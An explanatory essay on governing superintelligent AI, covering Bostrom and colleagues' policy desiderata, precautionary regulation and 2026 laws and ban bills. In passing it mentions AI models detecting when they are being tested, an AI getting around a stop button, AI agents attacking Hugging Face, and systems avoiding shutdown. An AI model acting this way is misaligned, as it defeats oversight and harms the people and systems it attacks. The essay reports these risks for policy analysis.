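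A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary posted on an online forum, suggests that people who judge policies by different standards might draw barely related conclusions from the same facts. One person may judge policies by how much people can consume, and another by their dignity and relationships. This matters little for an aim such as avoiding extinction, which nearly every political view supports, but much more for equality, which political views define in different ways.

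### The twelve desiderata

| Group | Desideratum | What it asks for | Circumstance behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon | AI could improve wealth and health much further and faster than usual |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and a cautious approach | The risk that AI destroys humanity may not be very small |
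| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Drastic measures in time, if nothing else would prevent catastrophe | Failures to cooperate could be catastrophic |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Stable politics, with little loss from chaos and conflict | Change could be too fast for existing institutions and agreements |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk | The risk falls on people who never agreed to it |
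| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny share of resources for each of many values that few people oppose | Enormous wealth would make many good things cheap |
| Allocation | Continuity | Order, safety nets and no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power | Wealth and power could shift drastically, and nobody knows who would gain |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | As little mistreatment of sentient digital minds as possible | Such minds would be unfamiliar, hard to see and cheap to create |
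| Population | Population policy | Coordination and foresight in creating new beings | Digital minds could multiply very quickly |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers with unusual amounts of all three | The problems would be new, deep and technical |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions that take effect worldwide, or slower AI development | Events could move faster than diplomacy |
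| Process | Adaptability | Rules and norms that can change to fit new conditions | AI could undermine principles such as consent |

Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

### Safety and the time to test it

The safety desideratum requires techniques that make a superintelligence behave as intended, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. The techniques must not be too slow or expensive, or weaken the system too much, because developers racing each other would be tempted to skip them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest judging a policy partly by how much good safety work it would lead to.

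In a 2017 talk, Dafoe described a conjecture about why those conditions matter so much. Alignment might not be very hard if developers have enough time to test the final system, as companies test a drug before selling it, but it might be almost impossible if they don't. If so, a government could help most by ensuring that developers have time for tests and lose little by running them. The comparison with drugs is optimistic, however, because some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

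### Drastic measures in an emergency

Conditional stabilization, the most alarming item on the list, applies if voluntary cooperation fails, for example after the invention of a weapon that almost anyone could build. Bostrom and colleagues want some actor to be able to take drastic measures in time. They mention worldwide surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. They propose using such measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow.

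Measures that must work in an emergency usually need preparation, which is dangerous even if the emergency never comes. Suppose the world faces a 4% chance of a catastrophic failure to cooperate, and preparing the powers needed for stabilization would cut it to 2%. If the preparation also creates a 3% chance that someone will use those powers to establish a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it makes the world less safe. Someone must also decide when the emergency has begun, and a leader who wants more power has a reason to declare one early.

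The forum notes describe global surveillance as seeming terrible and suggest looking for less sweeping options. Bostrom and colleagues mention milder preparations. Researchers could study global governance, governments could gain experience by solving existing coordination problems, and international bodies could discuss hypothetical ones. But Bostrom and colleagues also mention the option of favouring a path of development that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world. Everyone else would then have to trust that actor to use its power only for this purpose.

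### Compensation for imposed risk

A little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence with the people who build it. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits if the transition goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, whether or not the harm occurs. Compensating people in advance matters most when they could not be compensated afterwards, because they would be dead or those responsible could not afford to pay.

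This principle may appeal to libertarians even more than the argument that redistribution would be cheap does. Many libertarians reject taxes meant to reduce inequality but accept that people who endanger others owe them something.

At the $10 million per life used earlier, each person exposed to a 1% risk of death would be owed $100,000 in compensation. For eight billion people, that comes to $800 trillion, about ten times the world's output in 2017. No developer could pay this in advance, so it is more realistic to promise people a share of later wealth. That promise pays out only if humanity survives, so it must be slightly larger, at about $101,000 per person. At a 10% risk, the promise would have to be $1.1 million per person, and many people would refuse such a risk for any sum.

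Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying the principle too strictly. If inventors had to pay for every risk they created but received no reward for the wider benefits, they might stop taking risks that are good for society. They say this could be worse than a system that ignored both the risks and the wider benefits. But the warning applies less to superintelligence than to ordinary inventions, because its developers could capture a large part of the benefits.

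Compensation also differs from consent. The girl might prefer to keep her present life and refuse the money, but she can't opt out. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that some prominent researchers argue nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. People who accept that argument could still support compensation, but they would not think it enough to justify building superintelligence without consent.

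### Continuity

Bostrom and colleagues are concerned about two kinds of upheaval. "Concentration" makes wealth or power more unequal and, in the extreme case, leaves one person or organisation in control of everything. "Permutation" makes people's future positions depend less on their present ones, so that many of the rich become poor and some of the poor become rich. They don't predict either, but they think extreme forms are more likely in the transition than in ordinary times. Labour could lose its value, the first developer could dominate the rest, and automated police could keep a regime in power without public support.

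Owning a little of everything may not keep a wealthy investor safe, because some of the most important companies may not sell shares to the public, and prices may change before the investor can react. Someone who bets everything on the right company could also overtake even the most careful investor.

Since nobody knows who will win, most people have reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as they buy insurance. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although the expected number is the same. Continuity therefore includes safety nets and some guaranteed rights.

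This aim is less neutral than it seems, because people at the bottom of the present order have less reason to preserve it. Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another $90,000, and chance decides who gets which income in future. Each then has an expected income of $50,000, which is $40,000 more than the poorer person earns now. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that such random exchanges favour the poor at the expense of elites. They reply that people who support redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to narrow the gap, not to have a few poor people change places with the rich. They also present continuity as an aim only for those who dislike such upheavals or expect to lose from them.

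### What a small share of a vast economy could buy

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. For the world's population in 2018, the calculation is

7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = about $6 quadrillion

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in local prices. The economy would therefore have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, which is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about 210 years at that pace. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that output could double every year, or even every month, once human-level AI exists. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

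In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person about $530 a year. The same share of the larger economy would give each person about 75 times as much, or $40,000, and people would not need to work to keep that economy running. Bostrom and colleagues also promise futuristic healthcare and entertainment within the 5%, but their calculation covers only the $40,000. At the rates above, that income would compensate for a 1% risk of death in about two and a half years and a 10% risk in about 28 years.

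In such an economy, it matters most that nobody with great power is completely ungenerous. This idea is called epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small number. If whoever controls the $6 quadrillion economy is certain to give away 5%, each person gets $40,000 a year. If they are instead equally likely to give away 20% or nothing, the expected gift rises to 10%, but each person gets either $160,000 a year or nothing. Anyone who can no longer earn a wage should prefer the certain $40,000, because the first $40,000 keeps them alive and the next $120,000 only adds comfort.

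The richer the economy, the smaller the share of output that needs to be given away. At $6 quadrillion, 0.1% of output would be only $800 a person, but after nearly six more doublings it would be $40,000. The same reasoning applies to values other than human income. A government that cares only slightly about animals may permit factory farming while meat is expensive, but it would ban the practice once people were rich enough not to notice the cost, whereas a government that doesn't care about animals at all would never ban it.

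Epsilon-magnanimity can satisfy only values that need resources and that few people oppose. Money can't give everyone high status or a deciding vote, and a larger budget would not satisfy a religious group that wants to ban another group's worship. An income also provides little security if whoever provides it can stop paying.

### Digital minds

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for computation that is wrong in itself because, for example, it creates sentient minds and mistreats them. Policymakers could easily overlook it, because a digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress. Developers might create such minds by accident, since training often produces large numbers of temporary agents. Nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be for its welfare to matter.

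Digital minds could also multiply far faster than people. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every day, and had enough computers to run on, they would outnumber humanity in 33 days. A state that promised to support every child could not afford to promise the same to every copy. If each copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election. Democracies would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that money buys votes. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of dividing a voter's rights among the voter and any copies, so that copying brings no extra influence.

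### Speed, and principles that may need to change

Bostrom and colleagues want a political system that can make global decisions much faster than governments usually negotiate treaties, and even change constitutions quickly. They would also accept slowing AI until ordinary decision-making can keep up. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both accept this aim but use it to support opposite policies.

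Another commenter on the forum doubts that law can keep up at all. They argue that prison will not deter someone who expects AI to bring either immortality or extinction within five years, and that an inspector with a checklist might insist on an emergency stop button without considering that the AI could get around it. They conclude that governments can do little except fund AI research or destroy the chips. The commenter underrates ordinary legal pressure, because companies that need investors, insurance and large data centres have a lot to lose from breaking the law. The point about inspectors is more convincing, and is why the list includes technical understanding as well as speed.

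Some familiar principles might also stop working as intended. A contract is normally fair if both parties agree to it, but an AI that could persuade almost anyone of anything would make agreement meaningless. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. They also ask what reasons for political participation would remain if a superintelligence knew what citizens wanted and made better decisions than them. Participation might still be valuable in itself, or it might come to seem "quaint and perverse".

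### When the aims conflict

Several of these policy aims conflict. Safety testing takes time, so it can delay the benefits of faster progress. A singleton set up to prevent catastrophe would be the most extreme concentration of power possible, and the aim of continuity is to avoid such concentration. Being able to change the constitution quickly would help a government respond to an emergency, but it would also help a leader abolish elections. Strict protection for digital minds could rule out some efficient ways of training AI.

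Bostrom and colleagues say that a strong proposal would ideally satisfy every desideratum to a high degree, but they give no rule for what to do when it can't. The vector field can't provide that rule because it shows only that an aim should gain weight, not how much. Suppose a voter who gives safety a weight of 4 and speed a weight of 3 is considering a policy that adds one unit of safety but reduces speed by one unit. The voter supports it, by 4 to 3. If the prospect of superintelligence doubles both weights, the voter still supports it, by 8 to 6. But if it doubles the weight of safety and triples that of speed, the voter opposes it, by 9 to 8. Both aims gain weight in each case, so the direction of change alone doesn't determine whether the voter supports the policy.

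Some of the aims support each other. If every developer expected a share of the benefits no matter who won the race, they would have less reason to cut corners, so sharing the benefits with everyone could also make AI safer. A government unsure how to weigh the aims could start with policies that serve more than one of them.

People disagree about whether policy should seek more progress towards superintelligence or less. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing superintelligence, partly through hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that superintelligence be safe and arrive "eventually", which is compatible with a long ban but not with never building it.

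### Who is entitled to decide

The process desiderata describe a government that is wise, quick and adaptable, but they don't require it to be elected. Bostrom and colleagues discuss legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability mainly as principles that AI might undermine and that governments may have to revise. Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that people who judge AI governance by its outcomes may overlook whether its procedures are legitimate, a general criticism that applies here. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, also ask who should have a say in AI governance.

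Rost criticizes the vector field approach for providing neither minimum conditions for acceptable governance nor a way to classify failures. Rost proposes six conditions and finds that an imagined superintelligence with limited authority to govern fails four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might address two of these failures by limiting the AI's scope and making the system more resilient, but sees no existing solution to the other two. Citizens can't assess a justification they can't understand, and they can't effectively challenge a ruler far more capable than they are. Extra checks might not help much, because a court, a parliament and an auditor would all depend on the same limited human ability to understand what the AI was doing.

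Critics could reply that such a ruler is bound to fail a test based on democratic theory. Rost answers that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. That shows the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass it.

Rost's argument exposes a weakness in epsilon-magnanimity. Bostrom and colleagues say it could come from many actors with different values or from a single very powerful one that cared a little about everything. People might be equally rich in both cases, but under a single ruler they would depend on its goodwill. Rost, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, would call this domination even if the ruler never harmed them.

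### If superintelligence is merely possible

In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) thinks that parts of the discussion by Bostrom and colleagues depend on "unrealistically optimistic predictions" about how soon superintelligence will come. Rapid progress in AI since they wrote makes their assumption that it will arrive this century easier to defend. Symons also finds the discussion useful as a kind of fable, like the state of nature that early modern philosophers imagined to think about real governments. Even ordinary economic growth, for instance, affects what rich countries owe to poorer ones.

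A simple way to adapt the method is to average the two weights. If q is the probability of superintelligence, the weight to use today is

(1 − q) × X + q × f_Y(X)

With q at 10%, the libertarian in the earlier example would move from 5 to 7 instead of 25, and the egalitarian from 50 to 52. But the smaller shift applies only to decisions people must make before they know whether superintelligence is coming, and many of the desiderata don't require such a decision.

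Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity are reasonable aims even if superintelligence may never arrive, because a government or company can make its commitments conditional. A company could promise to share any profits above, say, 1% of world output. The promise would cost almost nothing if superintelligence never came, though it would need to be enforceable against a company that had become extremely powerful. Safety research and technical expertise in government are useful for existing AI too. Safety nets would help people through any large economic change, and according to the forum notes, the aims about allocation and process would apply to other technological revolutions. Bostrom and colleagues think mind crime could arise well before human-level AI, so that aim doesn't depend on superintelligence either. Voting rules for digital minds can wait longer, as long as governments agree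 on them before anyone can copy such minds on a large scale.

Speed and conditional stabilization are harder to justify when superintelligence is only a possibility. Emergency powers and surveillance threaten liberty as soon as a government acquires them, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Practicing international cooperation and planning how to slow AI if events move too fast don't have this drawback.

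Of these policy aims, expeditious progress depends most on the assumption that superintelligence is possible. People who doubt this can still want better medicines soon, but they have no reason to make superintelligence a goal of policy. Those who think it is possible but dangerous may want faster progress in medicine and slower progress towards superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues combine both kinds of progress in a single aim, but a government would do better to treat them separately.

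## How to design policy against a harm that cannot be undone

Safety rules usually follow a disaster. The Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and two years later governments agreed on the first international convention on safety at sea. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, Congress gave American regulators stronger powers over new medicines. People are harmed before the rules improve, but this process works as long as there are survivors who can investigate what happened and change the rules.

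Society could not reform after an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a technology has a 2% chance of failing disastrously each year, and that a reform would cut this to 0.2% (the numbers are invented). If society can survive the first failure, it can adopt the reform afterwards. If it can't, waiting for a failure before reforming means a 64% chance of catastrophe within 50 years, compared with 10% if it reforms at the start. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that humanity has been lucky with nuclear weapons but can't expect the same luck with uncontrollable AI, and would get no second chance.

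A few safe years would be little evidence of safety, because even if the risk of irreversible harm were 2% a year, society would have an 82% chance of getting through the first decade unharmed. Regulators can learn more from small accidents and near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but a weak system's failures may not show how a much stronger one would fail. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Policy therefore has to rely partly on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

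### Acting before there is proof

If the only conclusive proof of danger would be the catastrophe itself, a government must act on weaker evidence or not at all. If it acts on weaker evidence, it will sometimes restrict something harmless.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, tries to say when that cost is justified. He discusses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying the rule to every decision would be absurd, since even crossing a road can be fatal. Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable when officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

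The worst outcome from superintelligence is clearly catastrophic, and estimates of its probability differ so widely that officials could reasonably treat it as unknown. Whether avoiding it requires too great a sacrifice depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report accidents costs little, so worst-case planning supports it even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A permanent ban could deprive the world of enormous gains in health and wealth, so its supporters can't rely on worst-case planning alone and must also argue that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify that loss.

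Sunstein is also a well-known critic of precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he objects that restrictions can cause serious harm too. For example, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, so people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident itself.

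Restrictions on AI could likewise delay medicines or push development into secret programmes. If a government could enforce a ban only through total surveillance, the ban's worst outcome might be permanent tyranny, and maximin would no longer clearly favour the ban.

### Tolerable risk and the burden of proof

A law that only requires AI to be safe lets whoever applies it decide how much risk is acceptable. Other dangerous industries have explicit limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that industry should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and that one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

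A 10% chance that AI causes extinction within ten years would expose everyone to a risk of death of about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the chance of extinction at 0.12% by 2100, or about one in 64,000 a year. That is within the limit but about 16 times the broadly acceptable level, so by this standard even the sceptics should support reasonable precautions. A society might also want a stricter limit for a danger that could kill everyone at once.

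Tests can't show that a new system meets limits like these. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials in which failure means extinction. Critics can't prove that the system is dangerous either, so the decision depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring developers to show safety will keep some useful systems from the public, while requiring the government to show danger will allow some harmful systems to be released.

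In November 2026, a House of Commons committee proposed that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Under the proposal, developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators access, and a new regulator could pause training or prohibit release. At present, companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

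A law can also require governments to justify their restrictions. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law to ban superintelligence in Britain, would require the minister to publish a "precautionary assessment" before regulating how developers train AI. The minister would have to explain in it which threat each precaution addresses, how the precaution should work, and why the rules restrict no more than the threats require, and would have to review it at least every six months. Writing and reviewing assessments would take up the time of technical staff, whom governments find hard to recruit, but it would also expose rules with no clear purpose.

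### Keeping options open

Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it can be worth paying a premium to avoid an irreversible loss while people are still learning about it, much as investors pay for an option. Suppose that releasing an AI model would be worth 20 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 8. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the expected value by 1, waiting is worth 17, because the developer can cancel a dangerous release. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 12. If they reveal nothing, waiting is worth 7, so releasing the model immediately would have been better.

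The argument is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commons committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in Britain's protections. But stricter rules for downloadable models would burden the independent researchers and small companies that depend on those models.

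Inaction can also close off options. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, warns that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. A government that is unsure about a pause could first find out where the large clusters of chips are. ControlAI's draft would make major suppliers of computing power record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. This would preserve the option of a pause without requiring one. Businesses would lose some privacy, and opponents of a pause might object that keeping these records makes one more likely.

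A precaution can itself be hard to reverse. If a ban broke up a country's AI industry, lifting the ban would not immediately bring back the researchers and factories.

### Reaching every capable developer

One careless developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one, which makes the total risk 9.6%. A law that cut the risk to 0.2% at four of them would lower the total to about 2.8%, most of it from the developer outside the law. Even a stricter law for those four could not bring the total below 2%.

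Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They caution that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

The same reasoning applies to governments' own projects. New Humanist reports that Hinton, Bengio and colleagues criticised existing AI regulation for excluding military systems. ControlAI's draft would bind the British state as well as companies, though a government might find that hard to accept if its enemies were building military AI.

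Wider coverage requires some way to influence countries that refuse to join. Miotti would combine deterrence and control over chips with agreements between pairs of countries rather than a global regulator. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, and would have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Disruption might mean a cyberattack or even a military strike, which could start a war between nuclear powers. A coalition would be much safer if most countries joined willingly.

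### Rules that work in more than one future

Nobody knows whether AI will improve abruptly or gradually, or whether the main danger will come from AI systems themselves or from the people who control them. A policy designed for only one of these futures may fail in the others. For example, a ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent less capable systems from gradually disempowering people.

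Regulators often define advanced AI by the number of calculations used to train it, because they can count chips before a system exists. But if algorithms continue to become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today will need only 10^24 in about two years. A fixed threshold would gradually stop covering dangerous models. Regulators could instead judge systems by what they can do, but test results can be unreliable because some systems detect when they are being tested. A law could apply to any system that meets either standard, though it would also cover more harmless systems.

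### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize estimates of extinction probability, think much of this planning rests on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread through institutions that people controlled. They distinguish an AI system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. In their view, companies will not normally trust AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

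They object especially to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that as training becomes cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive measures to enforce such limits. The limits would also give a few companies enormous power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone. If the restrictions failed, society would have little practice at defending itself.

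Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which includes preventing harm and limiting the damage. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on defences such as email filters. They also support better reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and research to reduce uncertainty. They reject combining mild resilience with mild restrictions, because they think restrictions can make society less resilient.

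An obvious objection to resilience is that it requires survivors. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but humanity can't recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many defences work before any damage occurs, and that an attacker would have to get past all of them. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, different in kind from one with a known frequency. They argue that research can show whether the danger exists, and that drastic measures against it would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

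This answer is convincing for attackers whose abilities are close to those of the defenders. It is much weaker for a system that can find flaws faster than people can repair them, or one that gains people's trust before acting against them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without waiting for anyone to trust them with access. But Hugging Face recovered, as advocates of resilience would expect. The central disagreement is whether AI will far surpass the defenders before they can adapt, and neither side can yet settle that.

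Their practical proposals overlap more than their forecasts do. Both could support mandatory incident reports, independent testing and legal protection for employees who raise concerns, all of which the Commons committee recommended. They disagree about the power to stop development before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous.

### Fear and emergency powers

New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then regret it once the fear passes. It argues that new laws should be limited in scope, open to challenge, debated in public and reversible. It also notes that Peter Thiel, an early critic of excessive AI regulation, has large investments in AI companies. Those investments are a reason to check his argument, but the danger he describes doesn't depend on his motives.

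Powers to inspect laboratories, seize computers and shut down companies would be very useful to a government that wanted to control AI for itself. Expiry dates are a common safeguard against such misuse. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then repeatedly extended them until 2020. But one of these deadlines helped force Congress to stop the government from collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in 2015.

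Expiry dates are less suitable when a single lapse could be fatal. If a safety rule needs renewal every six months and each renewal vote has a 95% chance of success, the rule has a 36% chance of lasting ten years without lapsing. Even at 99%, the chance is about 82%. One solution is to make orders against particular companies expire quickly while the general rule stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Independent courts could review the orders, though this might delay action when a system is already out of control.

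ControlAI's draft partly follows this approach. The minister could order a company to stop using an AI system even if the company had broken no law, but the order would last at most six months. To renew it, the minister would have to review the evidence and give Parliament written reasons, but Parliament would not have to vote, and the draft sets no limit on the number of renewals. The draft also lets the minister suspend activities that probably break the law, and these suspensions have no maximum length.

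### Laws, bills and promises in December 2026

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules for the most advanced models, and six American companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Lawmakers in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt its development.

| Instrument | Action before harm | Who judges tolerable risk | Keeping options open | Reach | Dangers covered | Limits on its powers |
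|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk (in force) | Testing and risk reduction | Developers, with EU oversight | EU can order a recall | Models sold in the EU; military use exempt | Misuse, loss of control and others | Courts; no expiry date |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Published safety plans | Developers | No power to block a release | Large developers subject to state law | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Few powers to abuse |
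| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and outside audits | Companies | Companies decide | Six American companies | Depends on company controls | No new legal powers |
| US ban bill (not passed) | Pause, then approval before release | A new federal department | Temporary pause, permanent ban | United States; seeks agreements abroad | Superintelligence and dangerous abilities | Great discretion for one official |
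| UK ban bill, in ControlAI's draft (not passed) | Ban on superintelligence and steps towards it | Ministers | Temporary orders, permanent ban | Britain, including the state; seeks a treaty | Superintelligence and dangerous abilities | Six-month emergency orders; reports to Parliament |
| Draft international agreement (no government has adopted it) | Limits on training and research | A coalition led by the US and China | Halt until development is safe | Intended for every country | AI takeover, misuse, war | Decisions rest with a small council |

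### The rules already in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by ordering a developer to restrict or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and covers loss of control, but lets developers define what level of risk is acceptable. New Humanist praises the Act's democratic procedure but criticises it for having no expiry date, only regular reviews.

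California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, where danger could arise before a model is released. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

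Human extinction would be about 160 million times as deadly as an incident that killed 50 people. The law's low threshold is useful because regulators can learn from incidents of that size, whereas no one could learn from extinction. But the law does not require a developer to take more care over a risk to everyone than over a risk to 51 people, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay.

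The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors and is legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It could improve safety at companies that already want to be careful, but a company that fell behind its rivals could abandon it without penalty.

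### The American ban bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard reports that the House bill generally counts a system as "advanced" if its training used at least 10^25 calculations, and that the department's head would adjust this threshold every year. These adjustments would help the law account for better algorithms. An earlier bill in the same Congress used a threshold of 10^26.

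Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already public. This pause would have no fixed end date. A president who opposed the new department could leave it understaffed, which would prolong the pause, or appoint someone who would approve almost anything. The ban on modifying systems could also stop developers from fixing a dangerous fault, unless it exempted safety work.

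The definition of superintelligence matters all the more because people who recklessly broke certain rules could face 20 years in prison. Before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably meet that definition. According to The Standard, the House bill is narrower and covers only systems that surpass people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary's broader definition would be easier to enforce early but might outlaw useful AI that poses little danger.

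The bill also covers warning signs that might appear before superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists avoiding shutdown, hacking without authorisation, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and recursive self-improvement. The department could order dangerous systems disabled or disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's head would have access to companies' data centres and complete authority to define advanced AI. This would give one political appointee great power over the industry, including the power to favour friendly companies.

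Both versions were still in committee in November. Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda. The bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Wilkins reports that moderate Democrats may not support them. President Trump could also veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

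Critics mainly object that China would keep developing superintelligence while the United States stopped. Sanders answers that President Reagan negotiated nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would make international agreements and export controls official American policy, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not they were in place.

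### The British bill and the Manchester Compact

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, which wrote it, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports almost the same wording in the introduced bill. The definition avoids difficult comparisons with human intelligence, but a very good hacking program might meet it without being superintelligent.

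ControlAI's draft would also restrict four "precursor skills" that an AI could use with little human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills could count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. If a developer improved one by accident, a court would presume a substantial risk but would still have to find that the developer had been reckless. Making an AI better at programming in general tends to make it better at hacking too, so the draft could restrict far more of ordinary AI development than Miotti's promise to leave other AI alone suggests.

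The draft is better designed for learning from near misses. It would protect whistleblowers, and people who report accidents would have less reason to fear prosecution if they had taken the required precautions. The government would also have to rehearse its response to dangerous AI every six months. Even a supporter of "AI as Normal Technology" could welcome these rehearsals.

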